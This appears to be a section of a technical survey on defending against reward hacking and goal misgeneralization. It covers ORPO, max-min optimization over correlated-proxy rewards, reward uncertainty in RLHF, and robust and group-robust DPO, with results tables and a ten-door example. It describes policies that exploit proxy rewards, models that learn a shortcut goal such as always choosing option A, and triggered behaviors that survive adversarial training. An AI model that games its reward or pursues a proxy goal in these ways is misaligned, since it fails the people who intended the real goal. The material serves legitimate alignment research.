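### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. In its traffic example, the designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy reward. (Designers write a proxy reward, unlike a proxy goal, which a system learns.) Under the paper's definition, a proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward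 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy reward produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

Their remedy is occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time the policy spends in each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. ORPO maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's occupancy measure and the base policy's.

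Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build an ambiguity set from the same definition. Write $\mu_0$ and $\mu_\pi$ for the occupancy measures of the base policy, which they call the reference policy, and of a candidate policy $\pi$. Write $\mathbb{E}_0$ and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the corresponding averages, and $\tilde u$ for the proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The set contains every reward $u$ on the same scale whose correlation with the proxy reward is $\rho$:

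$$\mathcal{R}_\rho=\big\{u:\ \mathbb{E}_0[u]=0,\ \ \mathbb{E}_0[u^2]=1,\ \ \mathbb{E}_0[u\,\tilde u]=\rho\big\}.$$

Training looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward, $\max_\pi\min_{u\in\mathcal{R}_\rho}\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]$. The inner minimum has a closed form:

$$\min_{u\in\mathcal{R}_\rho}\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]=\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde u]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi,\mu_0)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde u]^2}.$$

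To see why, split each reward in the set into $\rho$ times the proxy reward and $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The adversary controls only the remainder, which it makes low wherever $\pi$ goes more often than the reference policy does. The chi-squared divergence measures how much this difference in behavior lets the adversary lower the reward. The subtracted term removes the part of the difference that follows the proxy reward, because the fixed correlation prevents the adversary from exploiting that part.

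The reference policy scores zero under every reward in the set. So if the true reward is in the set, the closed form is also a lower bound on how much $\pi$ improves on the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

### Where the reference policy never goes

The bound requires that $\pi$ never visit a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. All three constraints on the set are averages under the reference policy, so a pair with zero probability does not affect them, and the adversary can give it an arbitrarily low reward. An agent in familiar conditions therefore has a strong reason to avoid any action that leads to unfamiliar ones.

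This gives little guidance to an agent that is already in a new situation. In the ten-door example with *a* = 0, the reference policy has never acted with the coin behind door 3. The adversary can make opening door 3, opening door 10 and leaving every door closed equally bad, so an agent that judges actions by their worst case has no reason to prefer any of them. A designer could hold the reward for leaving the doors closed constant, and the agent would then stop in every unfamiliar room. Like the selective caution described earlier, this works only if stopping is fairly harmless.

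With *a* = 0.02, the bound is finite. Suppose the reference policy opens a door at random, the designers mistakenly reward opening door 10, and the true reward is 1 for opening the door with the coin. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 in training. The table gives the bound in the original units.

| Policy | Guaranteed improvement in training | Actual improvement in training | Actual improvement in deployment |
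|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens door 10 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Opens the coin's door | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The max-min objective selects the policy that always opens door 10. Its guarantee is exact in training. In deployment, the two rewards are uncorrelated, and the policy does no better than opening doors at random.

Goal misgeneralization is the case where the designers correctly reward opening the coin's door. If they fully trust this reward and set $\rho=1$, the penalty disappears and the method becomes average-case training, which puts the proxy only 0.02 below the intended rule. If they set $\rho=0.4$ instead, the difference grows to 0.18, because the adversary can choose rewards that heavily penalize the proxy's mistakes but cannot exploit the intended rule. Training accurate to 0.05 could therefore return the proxy when $\rho=1$ but not when $\rho=0.4$. The 0.18 difference falls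 to 0.06 when *a* is 0.002 and to zero when *a* is zero. Distrusting a correct reward can thus amplify rare distinguishing cases, much as reweighting does, but it doesn't help when there are none.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and tomato watering, and in language model training. For the language model, a 70-million-parameter reward model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter one supplied the true reward. Both methods use a separate network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the reference policy does. The original ORPO trains that network only briefly, so the researchers also tested a version that trains it thoroughly. All figures are in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero.

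| | True reward: ORPO | True reward: ORPO, better estimates | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: ORPO, better estimates | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 10.3 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
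| Language model | 8.3 | – | 5.4 | −1.8 | – | −0.1 |

The max-min policies had a better worst case than the original ORPO in every environment, but a lower true reward in three. In the tomato environment, ORPO with better estimates had the best worst case. The worst-case figures leave out state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. The max-min policy reached such pairs about a third as often as ORPO with better estimates. Including them would put the max-min policy ahead only if one of these pairs could have a reward below about −13,500.

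Every worst-case figure in the table is negative, so the bound does not certify an improvement over the reference policy in any case, although all five max-min policies did improve the true reward. Keeping the reference policy would have been better by the method's own criterion. Training evidently ended far from the max-min optimum, even though the adversary's problem has an exact solution.

The results also depend heavily on $\rho$, which designers rarely know. In the traffic environment, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the max-min policies trained at 0.3 and 0.4 had a higher true reward than the reference policy. ORPO beat the reference policy at seven of the nine corresponding settings. In the tomato environment, the max-min method beat the reference policy at five settings and ORPO did so at none, though ORPO normally searches a wider range of penalties.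 They picked $\rho$ by comparing worst-case rewards, which doesn't require knowing the true reward.

A narrower set of rewards, limited to weighted sums of features that the designers list in advance, gave positive guarantees. The resulting policies had a worst case of 0.20 in the traffic environment and 0.65 in the pandemic one. When Liu and colleagues then allowed rewards with features that the proxy reward had omitted, such as commute time, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee of improvement therefore held only when the designers had listed the features that mattered.

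### Uncertain rewards for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on a learned reward. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's score, while a KL penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail because optimization moves toward the responses that the reward model overrates most.

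The reward model is itself a trained system, so it can misgeneralize before the language model learns anything from it. One response is to represent what the designers don't know about the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score for a response with a distribution of possible scores $s$. Worst-case optimization with a KL penalty then gives the response an effective reward of

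$$-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-s/\beta}\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty that keeps the language model near its reference. A large $\beta$ gives roughly the average score and a very small one gives the lowest possible score. Several earlier rules for combining reward models are limits or approximations of this formula.

In the ten-door example, suppose the coin is behind door 3. Half of a group of reward models give a reward of 1 for opening the coin's door, and the other half give it for opening door 10. With $\beta=0.1$, each of these two actions has an effective reward of 0.07. If every model gives 0.9 for leaving the doors closed, the agent leaves them closed. But if all the models had learned from data with *a* = 0 to reward opening door 10, their rewards would match, and the formula would give door 10 its full reward.

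*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) minimizes the worst regret over a transport ball around a distribution of reward functions. This problem reduces to uncertainty about the average reward of each response to each prompt. The prompt distribution is the same in training and deployment, so the method protects against misjudged preferences on familiar prompts but does not model a shift to new ones.

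### Robust direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

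where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the reference model. The loss is low when training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. Since DPO minimizes an average over recorded comparisons, a designer can replace that average with a worst case.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) does this with a KL ball and with a transport ball, both of which let the joint distribution of prompts, responses and preference labels shift. The practical KL version weights each comparison in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is its loss and $\tau$ is a temperature the designer sets. With a loss of 1 for each wrong door and *a* = 0.02, $\tau$ would have to be about 0.16 for displaced coins to get 90% of the weight. The practical transport version uses the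 gradient penalty that approximates a small ball, so it creates no new prompts or labels.

In one test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences that mostly favored text expressing fear, then evaluated it on preferences that increasingly favored anger. Ordinary DPO did much worse as the preferences moved away from the training mixture, while both robust versions were steadier. In another test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of quality scores and evaluated it on five scores, three of which were absent from training. Both robust versions beat ordinary DPO on all five.

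Results on general benchmarks were mixed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one KL setting raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. A mathematics score of 0.03 is very low for a model of this size, so part of that gain may have come from preserving an ability that ordinary DPO damaged. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the transport version raised the instruction-following score from 0.55 to 0.62 but lowered the mathematics score from 0.08 to 0.06.

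### Shifts in prompts

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) focuses on shifts in prompts. Its adversary reweights the training examples in each minibatch, within a total variation ball. Mandal et al. applied this method to reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for the main results. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the better of two responses on RewardBench, a benchmark outside the training data.

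| Radius | Average | Reasoning | Hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 0.8 | 54.1% | 47.4% | 37.3% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The best average gain, 0.6 percentage points, is about the size of the standard errors. The gain in reasoning is larger, but Mandal and colleagues say they do not know why robust training should help there. At a radius of 1, the adversary can put all the weight on the comparison with the highest loss in each batch. That comparison may well be mislabeled or ambiguous, and average accuracy drops below the 50% expected from guessing. In the ten-door example with *a* = 0.02, a total variation ball needs a radius of 0.88 to contain the deployment distribution, but the reward models had already lost most of their advantage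 over guessing at 0.8.

DPO tolerated larger radii than reinforcement learning. On MT-Bench, an unfamiliar set of comparisons, DPO's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.4. On a second unfamiliar set, which tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers, it rose from 69.2% to 70.6% at 0.8 but fell to 64.5% at 1.0. Reinforcement learning did best at a radius of 0.1, gaining 1.7 and 1.2 points on the same two sets.

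### Shifts between groups of people

Averages can also hide poor results for small groups of users. *MixDPO* (2026) found that a Llama model trained with ordinary DPO tended to separate preferred from rejected responses less clearly for people from underrepresented education levels.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with the mixture set, which lets the proportions of known groups shift but keeps the preferences within each group fixed. As in group DRO, the algorithm raises the weight of groups with high losses. It also adds each person's group to the prompt, so one model can learn to answer different groups differently.

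In the first test, on 300 artificial comparisons from two groups, the method had a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary training and a method that weights groups only by size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, weighting by size had no effect, while the adversary still shifted weight to the harder group.

Ramesh and colleagues then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 examples per country. Over five runs, the robust method improved loss and accuracy in the worst group and narrowed the gap between groups. It increased the weight of the two countries on which the model had done worst before preference training. They note that the method offers no significant advantage when groups are about equal in size and difficulty.

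Three papers from 2026 combine or refine these sets. *TPO* protects against shifts in groups, prompts and preferences together, and reports matching or beating ordinary and robust DPO. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* applies KL and chi-squared sets to spans of text within a response and tests the method on mathematics and coding under distribution shift. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* instead allows for errors in people's rankings of a fixed list of responses. Its adversary ranks the responses in the reverse of the model's own order. Training this way largely preserved performance with clean rankings and improved it with noisy ones.

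### Testing for a learned goal

The experiments by Xu, Mandal, Ramesh and their colleagues do not show whether a model learned the intended goal or a proxy for it. The emotion test changes what the evaluators want, so a model can do well by compromising between fear and anger, whereas in goal misgeneralization the intended goal stays the same. RewardBench measures accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons, where an improvement could come from better ability, less damage from training or a better goal. The survey test measures how well a model matches different countries' answers, and the prompt specifies which country's answers to give.

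A more direct test could use the multiple-choice mathematics problems of Mishra and colleagues, whose models learned to choose option A when it was always correct. Researchers could move the correct answer to another option in 2% of the training problems and compare robust with ordinary preference training. They would then shuffle the options and count how often each model works out the right number but still answers A when A is wrong. A lower count with robust training would be evidence about the learned goal, because the written work would show that the model could answer correctly.

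Such a test would still cover only a proxy that the researchers planted. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that preference labels can be systematically wrong and that robust DPO protects only against the shifts its ambiguity set represents. Adversarial training can likewise fail to remove a conditional behavior when the search for bad cases misses the input that triggers it.
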